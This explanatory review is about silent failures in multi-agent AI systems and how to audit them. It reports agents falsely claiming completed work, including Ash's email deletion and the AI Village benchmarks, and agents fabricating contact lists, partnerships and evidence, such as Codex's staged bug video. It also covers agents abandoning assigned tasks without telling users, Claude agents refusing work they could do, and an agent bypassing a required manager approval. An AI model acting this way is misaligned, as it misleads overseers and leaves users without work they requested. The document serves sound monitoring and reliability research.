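*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses "bystander effect" to mean something closer to conformity. It tests whether a model keeps to its own reasoning when other agents offer answers, and proposes a formula in which independent judgement declines as the other agents' authority increases and as their models become more closely related. This is relevant to agents that repeat a complaint, or drop a correct objection, because of what others have said. The paper doesn't test whether an agent reports a fault that someone else has already reported.

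Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that two agents who make a decision together can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone. A larger group can avoid it only by electing one agent to decide. The theorem doesn't directly cover reports, but a company could apply the idea to them by making one agent responsible for each type of fault. That agent would need a way to learn about faults it doesn't have itself. If it shared B's false belief about invoices, giving it sole responsibility would make the problem worse.

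### When agents settle a problem among themselves

Most of these experiments had no human for the agents to inform. Anthropic ran one in which the fault was in the agents' instructions. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. They could not all succeed, so a human needed to know about the conflict.

Many runs went badly, but in some the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, agreed to stop, and asked for a human to intervene. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce of some kind. Other runs ended because all but one agent stopped taking part.

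In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents compared the speed of their versions, and those with slower versions gave up their assignments. This leaves two people without the work they asked for, and neither took part in the decision, though it may be a sensible way to choose a language. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents told those people what had happened. A task that agents agree to abandon is still a silent skip for the user unless an agent reports it.

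### How the hypotheses about escalation stand

None of these experiments directly tests any of the five ways an escalation might hide a shared defect, so they can only make each one more or less plausible.

No experiment included a repair, so the first possibility, that a repair reaches only the agent that reported the fault, is untested. The repeated failures across Bai and colleagues' frameworks show that one repair could easily leave other agents with the same weakness.

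It is also untested whether people wrongly blame the agent that reports a fault. *MAESTRO* does show that a diagnosis based on the final output can be unreliable. In one run, the system answered that its tools could not determine where a member of an Indian state legislature came from. One judging model labelled this an empty answer and another a wrong fact. The label affects the headline figure for silent failures, because the published shares add up only if wrong facts count as silent and empty answers as explicit. The same honest-sounding answer could therefore be counted as either a silent or an explicit failure. *MAESTRO* doesn't establish whether the tools were inadequate, which somebody would have to know before blaming the agent or the tools.

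Nobody tested whether merged tickets hide later reports, since none of the experiments had a queue of tickets.

The evidence on whether agents cover for one another is indirect and mixed. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a game and measured how much they worked on one another's files. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly worked on their own files, which avoided conflicts but would also make them less likely to notice and complete another agent's missing work. Sonnet 5 agents shared files much more and still got most of their changes accepted. As agents get better at working together, they may therefore mask one another's skipped tasks more often.

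The seizure simulation is weak evidence against the idea that agents who see a report add nothing. The debates are somewhat stronger evidence that agents give up correct views under group pressure. No experiment has tested whether a first fault report makes later ones less likely.

### An experiment on escalation and repair

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study of whether an escalation hides a shared defect. An experiment could use many small teams, each with three agents and a repairer, who could be a human engineer or another agent. Each agent would get its own copy of a settings file with the same false line, and the repairer could change any copy. The experimenters would script one agent's report, because if they waited for an agent to report on its own, the teams with a report might be those in which the fault was easier to notice.

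The repairer also needs some chance of finding the fault without a report, for example through a routine check of a few finished tasks. Otherwise nobody would ever repair B in teams with no report, and the experiment could only show that reports help. If $H$ is the hiding effect,

$$H = P(\text{B repaired} \mid \text{no report}) - P(\text{B repaired} \mid \text{A reports})$$

The value is positive if A's report hides B's fault and negative if the report exposes it. Four conditions would distinguish between the main explanations.

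| Condition | What the repairer receives | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The results of the routine check | Shows how often B gets repaired anyway |
| A reports | The same check and A's scripted report | Measures the effect of an escalation |
| Neutral notice | The same check and a notice of the false line that names no agent | Shows whether naming A narrows the search |
| Fault in A only | The same check and A's scripted report | Counts needless repairs to B and C |

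If the repairer fixes B less often after A's report than after the neutral notice, the problem is linking the fault to one agent. Without the last condition, a repairer that always rewrote every file would look perfect. Rewriting everything might be a good policy when the fault is a false line in a file, but it would be wasteful if each repair meant retraining an agent or shutting it down.

The main outcome would be whether B's copy is correct by a fixed deadline. The experimenters should also count B's unsent invoices, since a repairer can correct a file without restarting the agent that read it. They should treat each team, not each agent, as one observation, because B and C depend on the same repairer. They would need about 93 teams per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repair rate from 50% to 30%.

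A few additions would test the other hypotheses. Letting B read A's ticket in half of the teams would show whether seeing it makes B less likely to report the fault. For a drop to be visible, B would have to report the fault often enough on its own. Giving C permission to send B's invoices would show whether C's help delays the repair. A scripted report from C, sent after the repairer closes A's ticket, would test whether later reports get lost. If the repairer can reassign work, the experimenters could record how often it moves invoices from A to B.

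Language models could play the repairer in the first round, which would make it affordable to test hundreds of teams. Researchers should then use human engineers to repeat the comparison between A's report and the neutral notice, because a model that reads all three settings files in seconds may have less reason than a person to stop after the first repair.

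## Records from deployed systems

The experiments described so far mostly lasted minutes or hours, and the researchers knew in advance what the agents should produce. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long a skipped task goes unnoticed in a system that runs for months, or to who eventually notices it. Evidence on those questions comes mainly from people who ran agents every day and recorded what went wrong.

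### Eight weeks of one assistant

Wu studied a personal assistant that he designed and owns. It has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, have language models summarize it, and send him the results over WhatsApp and Discord. By June, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 broader checks.

Between April 9 and June 2, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. He sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

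| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody performed a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A new job never got onto the schedule |
| The error got lost, or lost its cause, on the way to a human | 5 | An alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" when a free quota had run out |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran in a cruder mode for five days |
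| A language model turned the error into plausible content | 4 | A model wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" after reading stray error messages |
| The operating system or messaging app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A safety wrapper needed a command that macOS lacks, so every tool seemed unavailable |

Most of these faults were in the ordinary software around the models, not in an agent's decision. The last example is still relevant to false incapacity beliefs, because an agent relying on such a wrapper could reasonably have concluded that it had no tools.

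Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The range must be approximate, since he also describes a nine-hour outage, during which three alarms failed, and a set of checks that did nothing "for months". Simple coding errors were found quickly. Failures went unnoticed longest where no test ran, for example in the operating system's permissions. Detecting a failure typically took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

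Wu says a human found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output, but calls this share qualitative and has no count to support it. One failure was discovered after someone complained that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed, and this has continued to find more failures than the automatic checks. However, it works only for output that somebody expects to see.

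### Four incidents step by step

In the first case, Wu and his AI coding assistant wrote a new daily analysis job, tested it, entered it in the system's list of jobs and deployed it. The job never ran because nobody added a line for it to the schedule that the operating system reads.

Three safeguards missed this. A checker that should have detected the difference between the list and the schedule looked for only one of two possible warnings. The tool for editing the schedule didn't check whether its change had gone through, so it could show a green tick even when the system had rejected the change. A job that never starts writes no log, so a search of the logs for errors found nothing. No agent could have reported the problem either, because none ever received the task.

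Wu's remedy was a program that compares the list with the actual schedule at every audit. For a time, the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times, and the audit is now read-only.

In the 60-day failure, a backup to an external disk stopped with a "not permitted" error. Wu tested and ruled out six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership, a conflict with another program and a loose connection. The empty results from his diagnostic tools, described earlier, also misled him, because macOS was blocking those tools too. He finally learned from the operating system's log that macOS blocks scheduled programs from accessing such disks unless the user grants them "Full Disk Access".

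(Weeks earlier, the assistant had answered an unrelated question by telling Wu to grant this same permission. It had mixed an old alert into the conversation and made up the instruction. Wu still counts this as a fabrication, since nothing in the conversation supported it.)

Someone auditing agent B from the invoice example could make the same mistake. If the auditor's program logs in with B's restricted account, it may find no unsent invoices for the same reason that B doesn't send any.

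In the third incident, some of the checks in Wu's system passed without testing anything. The program that ran the checks read the code for each one from a particular field in a settings file. In 67 checks, about 8% of the total, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code, got no error, and recorded a pass. This affected 21 of the system's 90 rules. Wu discovered the problem when he broke a new rule on purpose and its check still passed.

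The 13-hour silence is more clearly linked to what an agent did. After finishing a task, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. In OpenClaw, the open-source framework underneath, any text in that file acts as an instruction to the model to reply with a fixed code when nothing needs attention. OpenClaw deletes the code before it reaches the user. For 13 hours, nobody who wrote to the assistant got an answer, although each component worked as designed.

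### The audit score

Wu reviewed his own defences after 15 incidents. He judged that the checks in place beforehand could have prevented none of them and could have given a partial warning of two. For 12 of the incidents, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks he added afterwards appeared to block a recurrence at least halfway in 13 of the 15 cases.

Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The audit caught none of the 15 incidents in advance, but this is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it looks. A failure caught in advance would have had no silent period, so it would not have been counted as an incident. Wu makes this point about his unit tests but not about the audit. His checks may have prevented many failures that he had no reason to write up. The figure of 13 has a different weakness, since it reflects Wu's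 judgment of what his own checks would do.

Wu's practice of breaking the system on purpose is easier to defend. For each new check, he introduces the violation it should detect, confirms that the check fires, and undoes the damage. This exposed the 67 empty checks, other checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it only in their own text, and tests that made the same wrong assumption as the code they tested. He also ran 16 damage scenarios, of which 10 replayed past incidents and 6 targeted suspected blind spots. The defences caught all 16, but only after he had added checks in response to an earlier, imperfect run. Because the scenarios covered only problems he already knew about or suspected, the result is weak evidence that the defences would catch others.

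The study has other limits, most of which Wu acknowledges. It covers one system on one computer. He and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper, so an error in its understanding of an incident could have affected all three. The incident reports and code are public, so others can at least check the counts. The share of failures found by a human may be unusually high because Wu reads his assistant's output closely.

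### The AI Village

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village in public since April 2025. Agents built on models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a place in a shared chat. The staff give them a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the results as existence proofs, which show what can happen but not how often.

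The project's own history can also include agents' false claims, because a language model writes its summaries. In that history, AI Digest credits Claude Opus 4 with completing more than 50 benchmarks during a goal that began in July 2025. According to Tekofsky, the agent had done only a fraction of them when it claimed this.

Village agents often blamed their tools for their own mistakes. In a contest to sell merchandise in June and July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of two weeks on what it believed were system failures. Its post, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, lists an unresponsive "Publish" button and a drawing program that opened whenever the agent tried to continue. In notes on the post, staff attribute most of these problems to misclicks but confirm one real fault in the agent's terminal. The agent had also emailed the help desk and then ignored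 the reply.

During a debate week in September 2025, several agents stopped debating to document bugs. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that 48% of these bugs could not be reproduced and treats this as proof of user error. But the figure also implies that about half could be reproduced, so an operator who dismissed every complaint would have missed some real faults.

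On December 9, 2025, while two Gemini agents were again compiling lists of supposed faults, a staff member told the group that most of the faults came from wrong inputs. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a quick change of course. However, Gemini 3 Pro still asked for a human volunteer to test the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't reproduce them. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two outside observers of the Village, adds that the agent then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself and left out the staff member's correction.

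These agents complained openly, and their complaints matter here because of how other agents responded. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the Claude agents, usually the steadier ones, gradually came to distrust their own computers and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. If that is right, one agent's mistaken escalation led others to believe wrongly that they couldn't do the work, so they skipped it. However, Kozobarich and Horwitz base this on their impression from many hours of watching, and they give no counts or dated case that someone could check.

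A smaller episode from May 2025 is better documented. Three agents could not open a shared spreadsheet and reported the same "not found" error about 30 times between them. They concluded that the publishing feature was broken, but AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* suggests that they probably just lacked access. OpenAI's o3 then added two of the agents as editors, which fixed the problem for those two, but the third got the same error in the next shared folder. The third agent kept complaining, so the incomplete repair did not go unreported. o3 also tried to escalate to humans, but its fourth message to the help desk got no reply.

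### Beliefs that stay in memory

In February 2026, the Village agents discovered that any of them could turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites, after believing that they could not. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* calls this a "year-long misconception", though the Village was then less than 11 months old. It is the closest example in these records to a shared false incapacity belief. By itself, it doesn't show that any agent left a task undone because of the belief.

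The way Village agents keep notes helps explain how such a belief can last. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that after 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save in its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a shorter version. Agents tend to keep their conclusions and lose the doubts and reasons behind them. In October 2025, for example, the agents pitched a website to charities and received a polite, probably automated rejection from Heifer International, which they saved as evidence that the website was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams used the site to check more than 100 million people.

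Corrections can also last, at least for a while. According to *Saving Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced in 2026 that a hostile adversary was operating through its computer, but other agents talked it out of this in nine minutes. The correction was still in its memory a week later. The agent began to accept assigned goals again, which suggests that the belief had kept it from doing so, but it also went back to blaming bugs. AI Digest's November 2026 profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes the retraction as short-lived and also mentions that the agent approved a proposed change after checking three of twelve items.

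Another case suggests that an agent that reports a fault may come to look like the faulty one. In a 2026 game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, an agent called Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. A staff member confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents let their vote stand, and according to Kozobarich one of them later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any agent that later read that note would have less reason to believe Claude Code's next report. The game's rules encouraged suspicion, so this is only modest evidence about ordinary work.

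### Work that did not exist

In May 2025, while the agents were planning an event, o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted it, and Tekofsky estimates that the group lost more than eight hours. Later that year, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses.

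The best example of a skipped step comes from September 2025, when the agents ran an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. AI Digest records that they spent two weeks on it and recruited 39 participants before discovering that they had never set up the different experimental conditions, which were the whole point of the study.

AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning to find out how much of this was deliberate. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That is about 0.06% of the summaries, not of tasks or false reports. The low count suggests that most false claims came without any stated intent to deceive. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model writes the summaries of Gemini's reasoning, in which case the summaries could omit some intentions and include others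 that weren't in the reasoning.

### Completion reports that the system contradicted

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OpenClaw, the same framework as Wu's, and gave them email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered several workarounds and, with her approval, wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and saw the email still there. Ash had deleted only its own access to the mailbox, which also left it unable to check its claim.

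An omission in another test was harder to notice. A researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for every email from the past 12 hours and received a list of six. When he asked Jarvis to cross-check, it returned 18. Nothing in the first list showed that two thirds of the emails were missing.

Shapira and colleagues also describe OpenClaw's periodic check-ins, in which the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. If the agent finds nothing, it replies with a fixed code that OpenClaw suppresses, so the owner cannot tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran. During the study, these check-ins and other scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and people had to notice the failures themselves and restart the jobs.

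These cases don't show how often such failures occur, because the researchers were trying to cause failures and chose 11 examples to report. The agents often did involve humans, asking their owners for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to act on their own.

### Two practitioners' accounts

Nobody has independently confirmed the following anecdotes, but they describe mechanisms that the larger records don't cover as well.

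*We Tested the Action, Not the Outcome*, a March 2026 post signed by "four AI agents and one human", lists seven failures on a home network. In one, somebody copied a setting from a troubleshooting thread into an agent's configuration. The setting switched the software to test mode, which doesn't start the Telegram connection. The agent could not receive Telegram messages for eight days, but every health check passed because the program was still running.

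*We Tested the Action, Not the Outcome* also describes a case in which a human assigned a task in conversation and the coordinating agent wrote it in a memory file. The automatic check-ins looked only at the inbox, so they returned "all clear" for a whole day while no one worked on the task. A third agent did report a problem, but it had no record of having asked before, so it reported the problem as new at every check-in for two days, and nothing changed as a result.

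*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a more elaborate case involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex supplied a video of itself reproducing a software bug. When the programmer tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment built to show the bug. This is a false success rather than a silent skip, but it shows the risk of accepting evidence that the agent produced itself.

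### Is such disorder inevitable?

With so many mechanisms, it is tempting to look for a law behind them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* proposes one, the "Entropy Principle". It holds that silent failures are an inevitable result of how language-based agents work and that disorder grows exponentially with each round of interaction unless something outside the agents constrains them:

$$S(t) = S_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

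Here $S$ is disorder, $S_0$ is its starting value, $t$ counts rounds, and $\alpha$ is the growth rate. The paper defines $S$ as a weighted average of the shortfalls in message accuracy between agents, task accuracy, and consistency between sessions. Each shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so $S$ can't exceed 1, but an exponential grows without limit. With the stated rate of 0.0046 per round and a starting value of 0.1, $S$ reaches 1 after about 500 rounds, when no message gets through intact and no task is right. After that, the formula gives impossible values.

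The growth rate is also uncertain. The paper's text gives a rate of 0.0046 for its reference system, but a chart uses 0.040 for unprotected systems and 0.008 for fully protected ones. Unless the chart measures time in a different unit, disorder would grow faster in a fully protected system than in the reference system.

The paper reports an excellent exponential fit but doesn't include a table of disorder over time. The closest data it publishes measure how consistent information stays over longer chains of steps, and they are evidence against that fit.

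| Steps in the chain | Reported consistency | Prediction if each step after the first keeps 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 72% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 52% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 23% |

A constant loss of about 15% per step fits well. At that rate, disorder rises quickly at first and then levels off, whereas exponential growth would speed up. The paper also argues that more complex systems degrade faster, but in one of its tests, where some workers read data while others wrote to it, corruption fell from 34% with two workers to 7% with ten.

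The results also don't support the word "inevitable". When the experiment used a protocol that makes the receiving agent confirm each message, all the information survived in every scenario. In a separate set of 10,008 practical tasks, even the unprotected agents always produced correct files, though with lower quality scores. The paper recommends a set of protocols that its author developed, which gives him an interest in the conclusion.

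Some weaker claims may still be right. The paper reports that agents followed established rules 94% of the time in their first ten sessions and 61% of the time by sessions 180 to 200. Two points are too few to tell an exponential decline from a linear one, but they are consistent with the common complaint that agents drift. The paper's advice to enforce important rules with a program instead of relying on an agent's memory also agrees with Wu's experience.

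Wu's incidents, however, had specific causes that he could find and remove. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of the acceleration the principle predicts. In the Village, later models stayed on task longer and fabricated less than the models of early 2025. A system that runs for months will probably have some silent failures, but that is true of most software and doesn't require a separate law to explain it.

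### How many failures did nobody find?

Records from deployed systems can show how a failure happened, how long it lasted and who noticed it. They are much less useful for estimating how common such failures are, mainly because they leave out every failure that no one has noticed yet.

This biases the durations as well as the count. Wu's system was about three months old when his collection ended on June 2. The collection could include a failure that stayed hidden for 60 days only if it began by April 3, and it could not include one that stayed hidden for 100 days. The longest recorded silence may therefore reflect the system's age more than how long failures can stay hidden.

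The total number of failures is unknown because nobody knows what fraction Wu found. If he found half, there were 44, and if he found a tenth, there were 220. The share that humans discovered is uncertain for the same reason. People who read messages will find failures that affect messages, so the collection may entirely omit faults in jobs whose output nobody reads.

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show the rate of skipped tasks. A daily backup that fails for 60 days is one incident but could be 60 missed backups. To calculate that rate, an operator would have to count every task that should have run, including those that never reached an agent.

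Two separate searches of the same period would allow a rough estimate of what both missed. If one search finds $n_1$ failures, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a human reader finds 15 failures and an automatic comparison of jobs with their results finds 8, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 15 × 8 / 4 = 30. Together the searches found 19 different failures, so about 11 remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all failures are equally easy to find. Both searches tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Both would probably miss a skipped task that nobody wrote down when assigning it.

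## Ways to audit an agent that never reports a problem

Auditing a silent agent requires a list of the work it should have done, taken from a source other than the agent. For the invoices, a program could take every order shipped in March from the sales records, look for a matching invoice on the invoicing server, and print the orders that have none. This outcome check tests the records that a task should have produced, so it works even if the agent is mistaken or dishonest. Most of the other methods either help explain a gap or estimate how many gaps remain.

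### Checking the records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, the largest published test of outcome checks, which has 507 simulated business tasks. An agent talks to a customer played by another model and uses tools that change a database. When the agent stops, a program compares the database with the one that correct work would have produced.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an example in which a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. The check passes only if the request is on the booking and the support ticket shows the right resolution. It ignores the order of the tool calls, because an agent could reasonably read the ticket first or skip a redundant lookup. A model judges only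 what can't be checked in the database, such as whether the agent warned that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent ended with a message that signalled completion, had called at least one tool that changes records, and got no error from its last tool call. In 25% of the failures, or about one in six of all runs, a required change never happened. Some of those agents may have admitted the omission, so this isn't the rate of silent skips.

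The paper also has a narrower category for agents that looked up the information they needed but never made the required change, which averages only 2.9% of failures across 14 models. The two figures probably differ so much because each failed run gets only one label, and about 80% of failures were labeled as tool errors from which the agent didn't recover. A run with such an error can also leave a required change undone. The 67% figure excludes every agent that called no record-changing tool, including B.

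Most of the effort in an outcome check goes into deciding what the records should contain. In one ThinkingBox task, company policy required a manager's approval before a change to a $1,450 hotel booking. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded money and marked the ticket solved. A check of only whether the room had changed would have passed all 15 attempts and counted a correct refusal as a skipped task.

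A real company has no correct copy of its database to check an agent's work against, so it has to rely on partial rules such as "every shipped order has an invoice". That rule finds a missing invoice but not one with the wrong amount. It also can't find a missing invoice if the sale itself never reached the sales records.

### How much a clean check proves

Suppose an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen tasks and finds no skips. The agent could still skip some, because a skip rate of 3% would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. If the check catches only a share $d$ of skips, the bound for $n$ tasks becomes

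$$\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

which is about 6% for 100 tasks when the check catches half.

| Tasks checked without finding a skip | Upper bound if the check catches every skip | Upper bound if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The first row matters for an agent like B. If the 100 tasks include 90 receipts and only 10 invoices, the bound for invoices alone is 26%, regardless of the overall result. The sample must also come from the independent list, because a sample from the agent's own record of completed work excludes every task that the agent skipped and left out of that record.

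To estimate $d$, the auditor can remove some finished invoices from a copy of the records and count how many of the gaps the check finds.

### Claims compared with the database

Outcome checks also show how far an operator can trust an agent's status report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with results in published runs of two benchmarks. In one of them, AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for tasks such as payments and shopping, and can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a status.

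This is a share of failed runs, not of all runs, and it comes from only two of the four agent designs, with models as old as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out the other two designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, which are probably closer to silent skips than the false successes are. An operator who plans to monitor a status field should first check that it sometimes shows a failure.

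False claims of success made up 88% of the failures with a status on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Agents that made these claims typically read a lot of data and then finished without changing anything. A program can search for this pattern without judging the agent's honesty. For example, if a run's assigned work includes an invoice but its trace has no call to the invoicing tool, someone should review the run.

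The other benchmark, τ²-bench, covers customer service tasks and was run with newer models. In about 36% of 1,730 failures, the agent ended by claiming it had completed an action. In 44% it admitted failure or handed the case over, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures with false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

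False claims of success also made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result. Advani offers independent verification only as a possible explanation, since just one set of tasks allowed it and that set produced only 15 false successes. Even if the explanation is right, customer checks would do little to catch missing invoices, because few customers will ask a company for a bill they haven't received.

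### Nil reports and reasons for not acting

A nil report is a required statement that there was nothing to do or nothing to report. If every agent has to file one in those cases, a program can detect a missing report.

Disease surveillance has long used similar checks. Polio programmes ask clinics to report suspected cases regularly, even when there are none, so that officials can distinguish a clinic with no cases from one that has stopped reporting. Because a clerk can write zero without looking, programme staff also visit clinics to read the patient registers.

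GitHub uses a similar design in Agentic Workflows, its software for running agents on code projects. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, the agent has read-only access and declares the operations it wants in a structured form. A separate part of the system, with its own permissions, carries them out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists three kinds of declaration that are on by default, which let the agent report that it took no action, lacked a tool or lacked data. A later version of GitHub's documentation also includes one for incomplete work.

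If B declared that it had no invoicing tool, its silent skip would become a false abstention, which someone could correct. But B might not declare this if it treats sending invoices as outside its job. A stronger form would list every task the orchestrator assigned and require either a record number or a reason beside each. A program could then reject the form if B left the invoices blank.

The reason an agent gives for not completing a task should include something an auditor can verify. "No permission" is hard to assess, while "the invoicing tool returned error 403 at 14:10" shows that the agent tried. An agent that reports having no work to do should include the search it ran and the number of rows returned.

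Published evidence on these forms is limited. Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced dishonest answers by adding a status line to prompts, but they tested it only on tools that had failed. No one seems to have measured how often agents report a tool as missing when it is available, or fail to report one that is missing.

### Probing each agent and each tool

An operator could test whether an agent can use an invoicing tool by having it send a test customer an invoice for one cent. The operator then checks the invoicing server for the invoice instead of relying on the agent's reply. Running a capability probe like this for each pair of agent and tool produces a grid that shows which combinations work.

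When auditing a silent agent, it helps to run two versions of each probe. The direct version names a tool and tells the agent to use it. The ordinary version assigns work that needs the tool but doesn't mention it, as in normal use.

| Direct probe | Ordinary probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | No sign of this fault today |
| Works | Fails | The agent has access but doesn't use the tool unprompted |
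| Fails after a tool call | Fails | The tool, login or permission is faulty |
| Fails without a tool call | Fails | The agent believes it can't use the tool, or can't see it |

If only the ordinary probe works, the direct one may have been badly written or the agent may behave inconsistently, so the operator should repeat both probes.

Agents are often inconsistent, so one success proves little. In ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4 passed 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, failed 45 on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the total. If an agent uses its invoicing tool 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing a single probe but only a 17% chance of passing five in a row.

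The grid doesn't have to be expensive. Microsoft's cost estimates for ThinkingBox work out at about 8 cents per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 cents for Claude Opus 5, for tasks that are mostly longer than a probe. At those prices, probing 30 agents with 12 tools each would cost between $28 and $114, plus the staff time needed to make the probes harmless. (The estimates use list prices and leave out infrastructure.)

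A probe tests only the tool and situation its designer chose. It also can't detect work that the orchestrator never assigned, or a task that the agent abandons only when it has many others to do.

### Planting faults to measure reporting

Probes show whether an agent can do its work but not how likely it is to report a fault. To estimate this probability, $r$, an operator can plant faults, for example by withdrawing a permission or adding a false line to the settings file, and count how many the agent reports within a week.

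Suppose an agent reports 2 of 20 planted faults. The estimate of $r$ is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.32. The interval is wide, but this makes little difference here because an initial 20% chance of a fault would still be between about 15% and 20% after the agent reported nothing.

If an agent reports 18 of 20 planted faults, the interval for its reporting rate runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, and the chance that a fault occurred during a silent week would be anywhere from 7% to well below 1%. An operator therefore needs more planted faults to rely on an agent's silence than to check whether that silence is worthless.

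The faults should include several kinds, and the operator should count each kind separately. If 10 of the 20 were expired passwords, 10 were false limits, and both reports concerned passwords, the agent would have reported none of the false limits, and the upper bound on $r$ for false limits would be 26%. Planting the same fault ten times in near-identical sessions doesn't count as ten independent tests.

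The operator should also record how far each report got. If the agent mentioned 12 faults in its results and only 2 reached a human, the operator should fix the orchestrator's summary first.

Planted faults can cause real damage. An agent may save "I can't send invoices" to its memory, and the note will stay there after the operator has restored the permission. The agent could then keep skipping invoices without reporting it, which is the fault the test was meant to measure. It is sensible to use test customers, keep a private list of every planted fault with a removal date, and restore the agent's memory afterwards from a copy made before the test.

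Wu broke each rule on purpose and found checks that tested nothing, which is a good reason to plant faults in the audit as well as in the agents. The results of planting faults apply best to faults like the planted ones, and an operator can't plant a fault that nobody has imagined.

### Comparing agents and searching after an escalation

Another method is to give the same task to several agents and compare the results. In the invoice example, comparing B's tool calls with C's would show that the tool works and that B never tried it.

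Comparing agents' results won't expose a skipped task if all of them skipped it. Agents running on different models are less likely to all skip the same one. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8% of its attempts at ThinkingBox's car-insurance tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 63%. But different models can still share a settings file, and Bai and colleagues found the same weaknesses across agent frameworks. Duplicate runs also double the cost, and they need a copy of the system so that customers don't get two invoices. Most companies would probably use them only on a sample of tasks.

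An escalation should start a wider search. After A's report, the human should search every settings file for the false line, and then look for whatever produced it, such as an outdated list of tools. An agent that is already running may not have read the corrected file, so the human could probe each affected agent to see whether the correction has taken effect.

GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes the company's Agent Performance Analyzer, an agent that reads logs, results and failure histories for 236 automated workflows and scores them. On May 27, it found that two workflows had failed on every run for at least five days because of the same kind of execution fault. It filed a report on the failures, which no human had noticed. The analyzer's run took 10.7 minutes and used 12.2 million tokens.

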